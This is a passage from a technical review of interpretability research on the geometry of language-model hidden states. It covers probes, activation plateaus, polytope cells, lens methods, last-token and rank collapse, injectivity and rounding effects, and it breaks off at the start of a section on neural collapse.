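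A loss of dimensions can make a concept harder to learn from few examples, even if the distance between the centres stays the same. Suppose the radii are equal, $\|\Delta\|^2$ is 0.5, and neither concept varies along the line between the centres. With one example and 100 dimensions, the formula gives 2.5 and an error of 0.6 percent. With 25 dimensions, it gives 1.25 and an error of 10.6 percent. The error rises because, when variation is spread over fewer dimensions, more of it falls along the one direction that the classifier uses.

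In *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models*, Schrage, Irie and Sompolinsky (2024) applied the theory to several layers of Llama 3 8B and confirmed that it also holds for an OpenAI embedding model.

Manifold capacity, a related measure, is the largest number of concepts per dimension that a hyperplane can typically divide into two randomly chosen groups. The limit is two per dimension if each concept is a single point, and lower if each is a cloud of points. The same mathematics applies to probes. In 2,560 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate 2,560 points however a researcher labels them, unless the points have a special arrangement. Perfect accuracy on that many training examples is therefore not evidence that the activations encode the labelled property, so researchers have to test probes on new examples.

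Both theories predict whether a classifier added to the model's hidden states could learn a concept, but not whether the model has such a classifier of its own. The prediction is still useful to a developer who wants to train a monitor on those states. However, the Apollo researchers warn that features without a clear causal role in the model could mislead even a monitor.

### Structure that random concepts also have

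A pattern can also come from the number of dimensions or from the researchers' calculations. Researchers can check for this with a null model, by applying the same measurement to data that lack the structure in question.

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* reported that categories such as "mammal" and "bird" form the corners of polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes like the tetrahedron, and that hierarchies produce right angles. For example, if "mammal" is a kind of "animal", the vector for "animal" should be at right angles to the difference between the two. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha and colleagues (2025) also found both patterns in meaningless categories made from unrelated words, and again after replacing Gemma 2B's unembedding matrix with an untrained, random one.

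Much of the explanation lies in a step called whitening, which rescales the token vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. This pushes them towards right angles with each other. Suppose six tokens, $a$ to $f$, have vectors of length one at right angles. Call the first three "bleggs" and the last three "rubes", and call $a$ alone a "lant". If the average of its tokens represents each category, then

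$$\text{blegg}\cdot(\text{lant}-\text{blegg}) = \tfrac13 - \tfrac13 = 0 .$$

This right angle was supposed to indicate a hierarchy, but here the categories are nonsense. Their names come from Golechha and colleagues, who use the sum of the tokens instead of the average, and this relation fails for the sum. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so their token vectors can't all be at right angles, but in Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions even random vectors come close. The polytopes are even less informative, since any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron.

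Whitening can also hide real relationships. Golechha and colleagues found "joy" at right angles to "sadness", although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. A model may still arrange concepts by category, but these angles can't prove it.

Some structure does pass such a test. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that SAE features that tend to be active together also lie closer together than random geometry would predict. Results from *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that look for a concept in a few dimensions, are mixed. It includes a set of random nouns that should need many dimensions. In two of its four models, the nouns scored better as the number of dimensions grew, as expected. In Gemma 3 27B, and with some methods in Qwen3.5 4B, certain real concepts scored below the random nouns. Either those concepts don't have the shapes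 that the methods look for, or the methods miss them.

### How far the argument reaches

In the discussion under their essay, the Apollo researchers agreed that it contains no knockdown argument and said this is why the title includes "may be". Their examples prove that activations can be misleading, but cannot show how often this happens in a trained language model.

One commenter argued that a model that works well must carry some copy of its training data's structure, so a pattern in the data is often something the model has learned. Two papers from 2026 fit this view. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* traces the geometry of hierarchies to which words appear together, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* also starts from the statistics of text. Learning such statistics can help a model predict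 text. But the commenter also said that a model needs to keep only what improves its predictions, so finding a pattern in both the text and the hidden states doesn't show whether later layers use it.

Another commenter thought that finding "red square" instead of "red" and "square" does little harm. The only red things in the example are red squares and red circles, so researchers can add up their effects to get the effect of "red". The Apollo researchers replied that the same argument would justify using the raw values of individual neurons, which describe the hidden state perfectly. The right features are always some combination of those values, but the whole task is to find that combination.

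The most practical reply is to use information from other parts of the network. The gradient of the output with respect to the hidden layer measures how the output responds to a small change in each unit. In the $x^2$ example, this gradient always points along the output weights, so PCA on gradients finds the one useful direction. In the two-unit network, the gradient is (1, 1) for every input. The Apollo researchers recommend this kind of approach too, but they see it as conceding that activations alone are not enough, because gradients contain information that activations lack.

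A method for reading computation from activations has to include how the output depends on them, and adding activations from more layers doesn't provide that. If a layer only rotates a curve that the network ignores, a method that compares the activations before and after the layer will find the curve in both places. At the output layer, the unembedding matrix gives the dependence directly, so this criticism does not apply to the decision boundaries there. At earlier layers, the dependence is determined by all the layers that follow.

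## Are there boundaries inside the network?

Before the output layer, only the way later layers process a hidden state can create a boundary. The smallest candidate boundaries are the points where individual feed-forward units switch on or off.

### Cells cut by single units

Many older networks use units called ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The points where the sum is zero form a hyperplane, with the unit active on one side and inactive on the other. Together, the hyperplanes of a layer's units cut the space into convex cells called polytopes. Inside a cell the same units stay active, so the layer only multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. Later layers add cuts that bend where they cross the earlier ones. The number of cells grows so fast with the number of units that twenty units can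 cut a twenty-dimensional space into $2^{20}$ cells, or about a million.

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues proposed these cells as the basic objects for explaining a network. They give each cell a code with a one for every active unit and a zero for every inactive one. Neighbouring cells differ in a single digit and usually transform their inputs in nearly the same way, so a meaningful feature would be a group of neighbouring cells. When they grouped GPT-2 small's states by code alone, texts with similar meanings ended up together. But single directions in the same layer also mostly kept one meaning across many cells, which a strong version of the polytope view would not predict.

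Current language models fit this picture only roughly. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) lists the functions that replace ReLU in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, all of which curve smoothly where ReLU has a sharp corner. Llama's version, SwiGLU, also multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026) explains that such a multiplication makes the formula inside each cell quadratic even when the corners are sharp. Researchers can make the block linear by freezing one of the two factors at its value for a given input, but the result is guaranteed to match the model only at that input.

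Attention and normalisation cause further problems, because attention weights depend on the other tokens and dividing by a vector's length bends the cuts of later layers. Ma and Wolfinger treat information from other tokens as a jump from one cell to another. They also replace each smooth function with a small ReLU network that matches it closely on a chosen dataset. Many ReLU networks would match equally well, each with its own cells, so this procedure does not identify a unique partition for the model.

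Even an exact cell wall does not necessarily mark a decision. A network can approximate a smooth curve with many short straight pieces, and nothing important happens where two pieces meet. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) argues that the walls in feed-forward blocks do act as yes-or-no conditions that send tokens to different processing.

### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

Researchers can also ignore the units and test how far a hidden state has to move before the output changes. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated early hidden states of GPT-2 small towards random directions. The output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They call this flat stretch an activation plateau, and they found none around random points drawn from a normal distribution.

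Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved a state towards that of another prompt. Let $A$ and $B$ be the last token's hidden states after the first layer for two prompts. The team replaced $A$ with a mixture of the two, ran the remaining layers $F$, and measured how far the final hidden state had moved:

$$d(\alpha) = \|F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B-A))\|, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

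Between the states for "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" at the end, the output of Qwen2-0.5B stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at an almost even rate, and they take this as a sign that both states lie in the same region. That inference is shaky because each curve shows the change in output as a share of the total change, so a straight line could come from a slight drift within one region or from a wide, gradual boundary between two. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was also weaker in the larger Qwen2 models.

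There is better evidence that training creates the jumps. The team repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In untrained models, the curves were close to straight lines. They became steeper during training and were steeper in larger models. The team reports similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not for Gemma.

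Stable regions appear to be much larger than polytopes. Along the path between two dissimilar prompts, the output usually jumped once, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign. The path crosses even more polytope boundaries than this, because the count omits the other layers and any gate that flipped and flipped back. Janiak and colleagues call this evidence indirect, since a line through a region does not measure its volume.

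The two kinds of boundary may still be related. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the feed-forward blocks. When they froze these blocks' outputs at their average over the whole path, the plateaus disappeared, whereas freezing the attention outputs had little effect. The plateaus also became flatter with each additional layer between the changed state and the measurement. At the jump, more units switched on or off over a given distance than elsewhere. This fits the proposal by Black and colleagues that the boundary of a stable region is where many cell walls crowd together. However, the increase was moderate, and the evidence comes from example pairs of prompts in one model.

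A flat response might also be common to the whole region where hidden states usually lie. This can be tested with artificial states, which Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built from SAE features in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. The artificial states had less pronounced plateaus than real ones, even when the team imitated how often real features occur and the angles between them.

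In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) compared real states with artificial ones that had the same mean and covariance. They moved along a circle through two states and measured how fast the output of a few middle layers changed. The speed peaked between two real states but not between two artificial ones. The height of the peak distinguished real from artificial pairs with a score of 0.938 to 0.996 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. Matching the mean and covariance of real states is therefore not enough to produce the boundaries.

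### Which changes the network suppresses

Many researchers think that models represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so each active feature adds some noise along the others. A network that computes with such features has to suppress this noise and keep the signal. It should therefore react more to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change along a mixture of two. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction, mainly on Gemma-2-9B, which belongs to the model family that was the exception in 2024.

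They took the last token's hidden state $a$ at layer 2 for 30 short prompts and turned it towards a direction $d$ without changing its length:

$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,a + \sin(\alpha)\,\|a\|\,\frac{d_\perp}{\|d_\perp\|},$$

where $d_\perp$ is the part of $d$ at right angles to $a$. Keeping the length fixed separates the effect of direction from the effect of size. They then ran the model and measured how far the hidden state at the second-to-last layer had moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest $\alpha$ at which the median movement over the prompts exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the maximum movement that the less effective direction could cause alone.

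Suppose the two directions break the plateau at angles $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. For mixtures of the two, with $\varphi$ running from 0 degrees (only the first) to 90 degrees (only the second), they fitted the exponent $p$ in

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1 .$$

If each direction alone breaks the plateau at 30 degrees, an even mixture also breaks it at 30 degrees when $p=2$. The mixture breaks it at 31.5 degrees when $p=2.3$, and the angle approaches 45 degrees as $p$ grows without limit. An exponent above 2 therefore means the network suppresses mixtures more than pure directions. When $p=2$, the response is a quadratic function, which cannot single out more directions than the state has dimensions, as superposition requires.

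| Directions | How the researchers obtained them | Mean $p$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Differences between paired prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| SAE features | The most active features of an SAE | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | A search for directions that change later layers as much as possible | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Random differences | Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
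| Principal axes | PCA on 10,000 hidden states | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | Uniform draws from all directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The random differences are the most demanding control. Like the contrastive directions, each is an average of differences between real hidden states, but the paired prompts share no concept. The exponent for random differences stayed close to 2, so using real states doesn't by itself explain the effect. When the researchers gradually turned contrastive directions towards random ones, $p$ fell from about 2.4 to 2.0. The contrastive result also held in five other models, at later layers, and with other measures of the response, with mean exponents between 2.24 and 2.63.

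The effect is consistent but small (1.5 degrees in the example). Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think they underestimate it because their directions only approximate the model's true features. In a small artificial network with known features, the exact directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4, and directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them gave 2.3 to 2.6. That network has two layers and an unusual activation function, so the result is better evidence for the method than for any particular exponent in a language model. In preliminary experiments, they also searched for directions with the highest possible $p$ and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They conclude that an exponent above 2 seems necessary but not sufficient for a direction to be a feature.

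### Applying the output layer too early

Plateaus show where the output changes, but not what an early state represents. The logit lens, a popular shortcut, multiplies the early state by the unembedding matrix and takes the top token, as if the model had stopped there. Brett applied it across the 32 layers of Qwen3.5 4B and compared the resulting margins with the model's final loss at each position. The comparison used a penalty that is high when the margin is narrow, so a positive correlation means that narrow margins tend to occur where the model predicts poorly.

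In layers 4 to 20, the margins were near zero and the penalty had no correlation with the loss. In layers 24 to 28, the correlation was −0.29, so positions with narrow margins tended to have slightly better final predictions. In layers 31 and 32, it was 0.836. Treating a narrow margin as a sign of uncertainty would therefore work well at layer 31 but be misleading at layer 26. This result comes from a single model, but it shows that what a margin indicates can change with depth.

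For example, let the output vectors of "October" and "September" be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and suppose the later layers always swap a state's two coordinates. The early state (1, 2) becomes (2, 1), and the model outputs "October". The logit lens, applied before the swap, gives "September" with a margin of 1. It picks the wrong token for every state except exact ties, although each early state fully determines the answer. The model never applies the unembedding matrix at that layer, so the researcher adds the boundaries there, just as a researcher adds a probe's hyperplane. Brett likewise warns against treating the early margins as the output of a classifier inside the model.

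The Geometric Lens, a method from Ma and Wolfinger, passes a hidden state through all the later layers but allows attention only to the state's own position. The top token at the end becomes the label of the region where the state lies.

Ma and Wolfinger tested the method on factual questions with misleading context. One prompt describes a fictional world in which Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, then asks which city the Louvre is in. The answer is still Paris, but most models named one of the swapped cities more than 90 percent of the time. The researchers then took the label at layer 20 as the answer. Averaged over four models and three sets of prompts, the Geometric Lens gave the right city 38 percent of the time, with results ranging from 6 to 61 percent. Patchscopes, which inserts the hidden state into a different prompt and lets the model continue, averaged 21 percent, the logit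 lens 15 percent, and the models' own outputs 4 percent.

However, the Geometric Lens also prevents the later layers from attending to "Marseille" and "Lyon", the words that mislead the model. The test therefore shows what the model would output if it could not attend to the rest of the prompt after layer 20. In the real run it can, so the label "Paris" might not describe any step in how the model reached "Lyon". The choice of layer may also favour the Geometric Lens. Ma and Wolfinger picked layer 20 because the method had tended to give factually correct tokens around that layer in earlier examples, and the other methods might do better at another depth. Ma and Wolfinger have not yet tested whether changing a state's label changes the model's answer.

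### Building blocks or a by-product of robustness?

A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's report argued that plateaus need no special theory. In the commenter's view, a model that works well has to respond similarly to similar inputs, so its output can't change much around any real state. Random changes would also have little effect because they are nearly at right angles to the directions the model uses. Heimersheim replied that this doesn't explain how the network achieves its stability. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus might reflect learned robustness, or a mechanism that returns stray states to a thin surface. They argue that in either case, an exponent above 2 still shows that the network treats some directions differently.

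Finlayson and colleagues made the most direct attempt to show that the regions matter. They added a vector to the hidden states of English text at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to make the model continue in Chinese. One version used a fixed strength, tuned in advance. Another adjusted the strength for each token so that the state landed at the bottom of the neighbouring "basin", where the later layers responded least to small changes. On web text, the adjustment raised the share of Chinese tokens from 74.8 to 77.9 percent and lowered the share of tokens in other scripts from 8.2 to 6.6 percent. They conclude that basins play an active role in the computation. But many other rules for varying the strength by token might also beat a fixed strength, so the experiment needs a comparison with a rule that ignores the basins.

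The exponent test needs a similar control. Researchers could build a small network that resists noise but has as many dimensions as features, so it has no interference between features to correct. If $p$ also rises above 2 in that network, the exponent cannot count as evidence for superposition. They could also train two copies of a language model on the same text, adding noise to the hidden states of one. If that copy had wider plateaus but the same abilities, the result would favour the robustness explanation.

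If stable regions are building blocks of the computation, two states in the same region should be interchangeable for everything that follows. The experiments so far don't test this, because they mostly measure the response at the position where the researchers changed the state. Later tokens can also attend to that position, so a difference that leaves the next token unchanged might affect a word ten tokens later. To test this, researchers could swap states within a region, swap states the same distance apart across a boundary, and compare how much the model's later text changes. If swaps within a region changed it as much as swaps across a boundary, the regions would describe only how stable the next token is.

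## Does closeness between hidden states mean lost information?

Two prompts that call for the same next token can have nearly identical final hidden states without harm. Closeness matters when the correct answers differ, such as when a model has to count the ones in a string of 100 ones and in a string of 101. One group of researchers has proved that the final states for such prompts get arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer, and another has proved that they almost surely never coincide. These results are compatible, and neither shows what a model can do with the remaining difference.

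### The effect of one more repeated token

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, compared a prompt with a copy that repeats the last token once more. They proved that the two prompts' final states approach each other as the prompts get longer, which is last-token collapse.

Hidden states end up close because attention takes an average. Suppose a prompt is a 0 followed by $n$ ones, and a head attends equally to every token. With 100 ones, the 0 gets 1/101 of the attention, and with 101 ones it gets 1/102, a difference of about 0.0001. Both prompts end in the same token, so the residual stream at the last position starts from the same embedding. The states are therefore nearly equal after the first layer, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

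The proof assumes that token vectors and attention scores are bounded, and that the effect of position on attention fades to zero with distance. The assumption about position is doubtful for the many models that use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position. Barbero and colleagues concede that RoPE may not always meet it, but they cite experiments, including one with an untrained single layer, where the states converged at similar sequence lengths with RoPE, with two other position methods and with none.

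The theorem also doesn't give the length at which the states become too close. A head can increase that length by attending sharply. If its score for the repeated token is 10 higher than for any other token, one copy weighs as much as $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, other tokens. In a prompt with 22,000 other tokens, one copy gets half the attention and two copies get two thirds. Sharp attention helps much less when almost all the tokens are the same. For one 0 and $n$ ones, an extra 1 changes the 0's share of the attention by at most about $1/(4n)$, whatever the fixed scores are.

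Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in a trained model, Google's open-weight Gemma 7B, by asking it to count the ones in strings that differed by a single 1. At around 50 digits, the difference between the final states was close to the limit of the number format's precision. With random digits, the difference also shrank as the strings got longer, but more slowly. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

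They also found errors in Gemini 1.5. When they asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in 0, it started to answer 1 at about 300 digits. It did much better when the 0 came first and they asked for the first digit, or when they added a hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1. The hint changes the hidden states, so this doesn't prove that the information was there without it. But it does show that the same weights could do the task beyond 300 digits. The theorem doesn't cover this case directly, because a string ending in 0 and one ending in 1 do not differ by a repeated token.

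Newer models still make such errors. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 characters. The models copied random letters almost perfectly but sometimes failed badly on long runs of one letter. When asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 once wrote 79,984 characters.

### Why distinct prompts almost surely get distinct states

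Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a decoder-only transformer almost surely gives every prompt its own final state. "Injective" means that no two inputs share an output. For two prompts $s$ and $s'$, consider the squared distance between their final states as a function of all the model's weights $\theta$:

$$g(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2 .$$

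If the model uses smooth activation functions, $g$ is real-analytic, meaning a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a page has no area. A single choice of weights that gives the prompts different states rules out the first possibility. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one, for example by making a head attend almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ.

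Random starting weights then have zero probability of landing in the exceptional set. The result holds for all pairs of prompts at once because a finite vocabulary and context length allow only finitely many pairs. It still holds after training because a gradient descent step almost surely can't map a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume.

The example with the 0 and the ones shows how weak this guarantee is. If a single weight $\theta$ multiplies the share of attention, the two states are $\theta/101$ and $\theta/102$. They are equal only when $\theta$ is zero, but we can make the gap as small as we like by choosing a small enough $\theta$.

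Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions among the hidden states of 100,000 prompts from collections of text and code, comparing about 5 billion pairs. They counted two states as colliding if they were less than $10^{-6}$ apart, and found no collisions in any of their models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair in the last layer was 0.62 apart. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible token to each. This gave 343 billion pairs in Gemma3-1B, and again they found no collisions.

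These tests include few of the prompts for which Barbero and colleagues predict collapse. Ordinary text rarely contains long runs of one token, and the exhaustive search varied the last token, whereas last-token collapse requires prompts that end in the same token. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, paid more attention to the pairs that are hardest to distinguish. He divided the distance between two prompts' hidden states by the number of tokens in which the prompts differ. For the pairs with the lowest ratios, the ratio fell as prompts got longer. In his sample of prompts, he found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but he found a few at 4 bits.

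### A gap that rounding erases

The injectivity theorem concerns real-valued weights and allows exceptions on a set of zero volume. A computer can represent only finitely many weight settings, and a finite set has zero volume, so strictly speaking, every model a computer can store could be an exception. The theorem still gives a good reason to expect that states differ before rounding.

In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are $2^{-7}$, or about 0.0078, apart. Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream is 1, and the head adds the share of attention that the 0 receives. For 100 and 101 ones, the exact results are

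$$1+\tfrac{1}{101}\approx 1.00990, \qquad 1+\tfrac{1}{102}\approx 1.00980 .$$

Both round to 1.0078125. In exact arithmetic the coordinates differ, but after rounding they are the same.

Larger weights can prevent this. If the head multiplies the share by 1,000 before adding it, the sums round to 10.875 and 10.8125. But with 1,000 and 1,001 ones, the shares 1/1,001 and 1/1,002 round to the same bfloat16 number, and no weight applied afterwards can separate them. Programs that keep more digits between steps can distinguish longer strings.

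Rounding can also stop a sum from growing. If a program adds 1 repeatedly in bfloat16, the total stops at 256, because 257 lies halfway between two available numbers and rounds back down. Attention divides by a sum with one term per token. Guo and colleagues prove that if a program adds these terms one by one with rounding, extra copies of a token eventually leave the logits exactly unchanged. If a model has correctly copied a long run of one letter, it then can't stop at the end of the run, because it gives the same output after the last letter as after the one before.

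The proof covers models without position information and models whose position bias becomes constant at long distances, but not models that use RoPE. The mechanism also depends on the number format the program uses for addition. In float32, a running total of ones stops increasing only at 16,777,216, so a program that adds in float32 will not fail at 300 letters for this reason.

Guo and colleagues also trained small models to copy strings of up to 2,000 letters. Near that length, six-layer models with RoPE copied only 26 percent of strings made of a single letter, with large differences between training runs. A two-layer model copied all of them, even with simulated 8-bit rounding in its linear layers. In this model, position affected the information that heads pass on as well as which tokens they attend to. Four heads encoded a token's distance from a marker as its remainders after division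 by 5, 7, 11 and 13, which together identify any distance below 5,005. The model's accuracy on random strings longer than that fell to almost zero. Low precision therefore doesn't make the task impossible if the model stores position in a form that survives rounding.

### States that differ, and differences a model uses

A model can give the wrong answer long before rounding makes two states equal. If the final states for 100 and 101 ones lie in the same decision region, greedy decoding picks the same token for both, and higher precision won't help unless it moves one of them across a boundary. The injectivity theorem establishes that the states differ, but not that the difference could be recovered or that the model's later layers use it.

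SIPIT, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues, reconstructs a prompt from the hidden states at every position in one layer. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. It also worked on short prompts in Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. But SIPIT only has to work out one token from each state, because it has already recovered the earlier ones. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work.

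Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, tried this harder task by training a decoder to reconstruct passages of up to 512 tokens from a small transformer's last state. The decoder recovered 5.0 percent of the tokens, compared with 4.7 percent from an untrained transformer's state. The untrained transformer is almost surely injective too, so having a distinct state for every prompt guarantees very little about how much a decoder can recover. When Badger trained a transformer of the same size specifically to store its input, a new decoder recovered 33.5 percent, so the size of the vector was not the only obstacle. A better decoder might recover more in every case.

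The third claim can fail even when the second holds. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested whether small Llama and Qwen models could count how often a word appeared in a short list. For ten repetitions of "apple", Llama-3.2-1B answered 8. Yet at the layer where the wrong answer took over, a linear probe recovered the number of repetitions with an $R^2$ of 0.997. The number of repetitions also determines prompt length in these lists, so the probe may have read length instead of a count, but either would have been enough to answer correctly.

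In Llama-3.2-3B, Venkatesh traced much of the error to a late feed-forward block. Replacing the block's output with its average over lists of different words changed the model's count for a ten-word list from 14 to 11. The model answered correctly when commas or line breaks separated the words. Because the model answered incorrectly even though its states contained enough information, counting errors are weak evidence of collapse, especially in short lists.

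### Rank collapse and the pull towards one point

Rank collapse grows with depth, whereas last-token collapse grows with the length of the prompt. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved in 2021 that attention layers without skip connections drive all the tokens' states towards a single direction. A skip connection adds the old value of the residual stream to the layer's output, which carries it into the next layer. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) explains that the convergence is doubly exponential in depth, so the differences between the states shrink much faster than they would by a fixed factor at each layer.

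A two-token example shows how skip connections slow the convergence of hidden states. Suppose the first token attends only to itself and the second attends equally to both. Without a skip connection, each layer halves the distance between their states, leaving about a thousandth of it after ten layers. With a skip connection, each layer adds the attention average to the old state, so the distance grows by half while the first state doubles in length. Relative to that length, the distance shrinks by only a quarter per layer, and 5.6 percent of it remains after ten layers. In the setting of the 2021 proof, convergence speeds up because similar states also produce similar attention weights.

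Geshkovski and colleagues study the same pull in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*. They treat tokens as particles on a sphere and depth as time. In the simplest version, which replaces all the learned matrices with the identity, the direction $x_i$ of token $i$ changes according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_i\Bigl(\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_j e^{\beta\,x_i\cdot x_j}\,x_j\Bigr).$$

Here $\beta$ sets how sharply attention concentrates, $Z_i$ makes the weights sum to one, and $P_i$ keeps only the motion along the sphere. Every token attracts every other, and the attraction is strongest between nearby tokens. As depth grows without limit, all the tokens converge to one point, but they can first stay in several separate clusters for a long time.

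Learned matrices can also push tokens apart. In July 2026, researchers compared trained models with copies that had random weights of the same overall size. In the random copy of GPT-2 Large, most pairs of tokens in a prompt had a cosine above 0.9 by the fifth layer, whereas the trained model kept them much further apart. RankMe stayed around 250 in the trained models and fell quickly in the random ones. (The prompts had at most 512 tokens, which limits how high this number can go.)

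ALBERT is a useful test because it applies the same block at every layer, so researchers can run it for more layers than it had in training. The base version kept its RankMe high over the 12 layers it was trained with. When the researchers ran it for longer, RankMe dropped, and by about layer 20 the hidden states of all the tokens pointed in the same direction. The weights evidently prevent collapse only over the depth they were trained for. This supports the claim that training counteracts the architecture's tendency toward collapse. However, GPT-2 and ALBERT are both small models from 2019, and the experiments don't measure how much closeness within the normal depth harms predictions.

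### Why models attend to the first token

Many attention heads give most of their attention to the first token, usually the start marker. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that this limits how much tokens mix. In a head they examined in Gemma 7B, the vector the head passes on from the start marker was very short, so attending to the marker adds almost nothing to a token's state. If a head gives the marker 80 percent of its attention, only 20 percent is left to mix in information from other tokens.

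If attending to the first token serves this purpose, larger models and longer contexts should show more of it. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the first token more than 80 percent of their attention on average rises from 46 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model to 78 percent in the 405-billion-parameter model. Small models trained on longer contexts also developed the pattern, while those trained on contexts of 128 tokens hardly did.

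The team also changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread much more to other tokens when they removed the start marker. However, removing the marker can also damage a model in other ways. When they removed it from the input of a small model trained with the marker always in first position, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A fairer test would compare two working models, one of them trained in a way that prevents heavy attention to the first token.

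The paper also proves that rank collapse implies last-token collapse. The rows of the matrix $V$ are a prompt's final-layer states, and every row of $\bar V$ is their average. If $\|V-\bar V\|_F < \Delta/2$, each state is less than $\Delta/2$ from the average, so the last two are less than $\Delta$ apart. Because a token's state does not depend on later tokens, these two are the final states of the shorter and longer prompts in last-token collapse.

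The last two states can be identical even when the full set is far from equal, as with one-dimensional states at 0, 10 and 10. A high effective rank within a prompt therefore can't rule out last-token collapse. Matrix entropy can also be low when the states have not collapsed, because the long first-token vector that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied can lower it even while attention to that token keeps the other tokens' states apart.

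### How to find out whether collapse causes errors

Nobody has established how often collapse causes errors in current models. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026) comes close to a direct test in text-to-speech models, which also lose track of repeated words. If repetition pulled the decoder's states together, small differences between them should shrink from one repetition to the next. In each of five model checkpoints, the difference that grew most did so by a factor of between 21 and 348. Differences in the direction that carries the count could still have shrunk. But more evenly spread attention was associated with better counting, the opposite of what the collapse account predicts.

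The lengths at which language models fail also suggest more than one cause. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that one model copied up to 420 repeated items exactly but could count only up to 352, while another copied up to 448 but could count only up to 89. States becoming too similar at a single length would not explain why the second model's counting failed so much earlier than its copying.

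A decisive test would use a current open-weight model and pairs of prompts that differ by one repeated token and require different answers. Researchers could run the same weights in bfloat16 and float32. Errors that disappear in float32 come from rounding. For the remaining errors, they could train a probe to tell the paired prompts apart at some prompt lengths and test it at others. If the probe succeeds, they could widen the gap between the two states along its direction. If this corrects the answer, the difference had been too small for the later layers to use. An unchanged answer would suggest a fault elsewhere, like the late block that Venkatesh found. To estimate how often this matters in practice, they would need to repeat the test on server logs, tables and code, where long repetitions occur naturally.

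## Do hidden states gather at one point per next token?

Late in an image classifier's training, the last-layer hidden states of all the training images of cats can gather near one point, and those of all the dogs near another. This is called neural collapse. Once each class has shrunk to a point, the positions of those points determine the decision boundaries.

### Four properties of a collapsed classifier

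Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of image network on seven datasets, and continued long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. Let $\mu_c$ be the mean of the last hidden states of class $c$, $\mu_G$ the average of these means, and $C$ the number of classes. Four things happened together:

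1. The states of each class gathered at the class mean.
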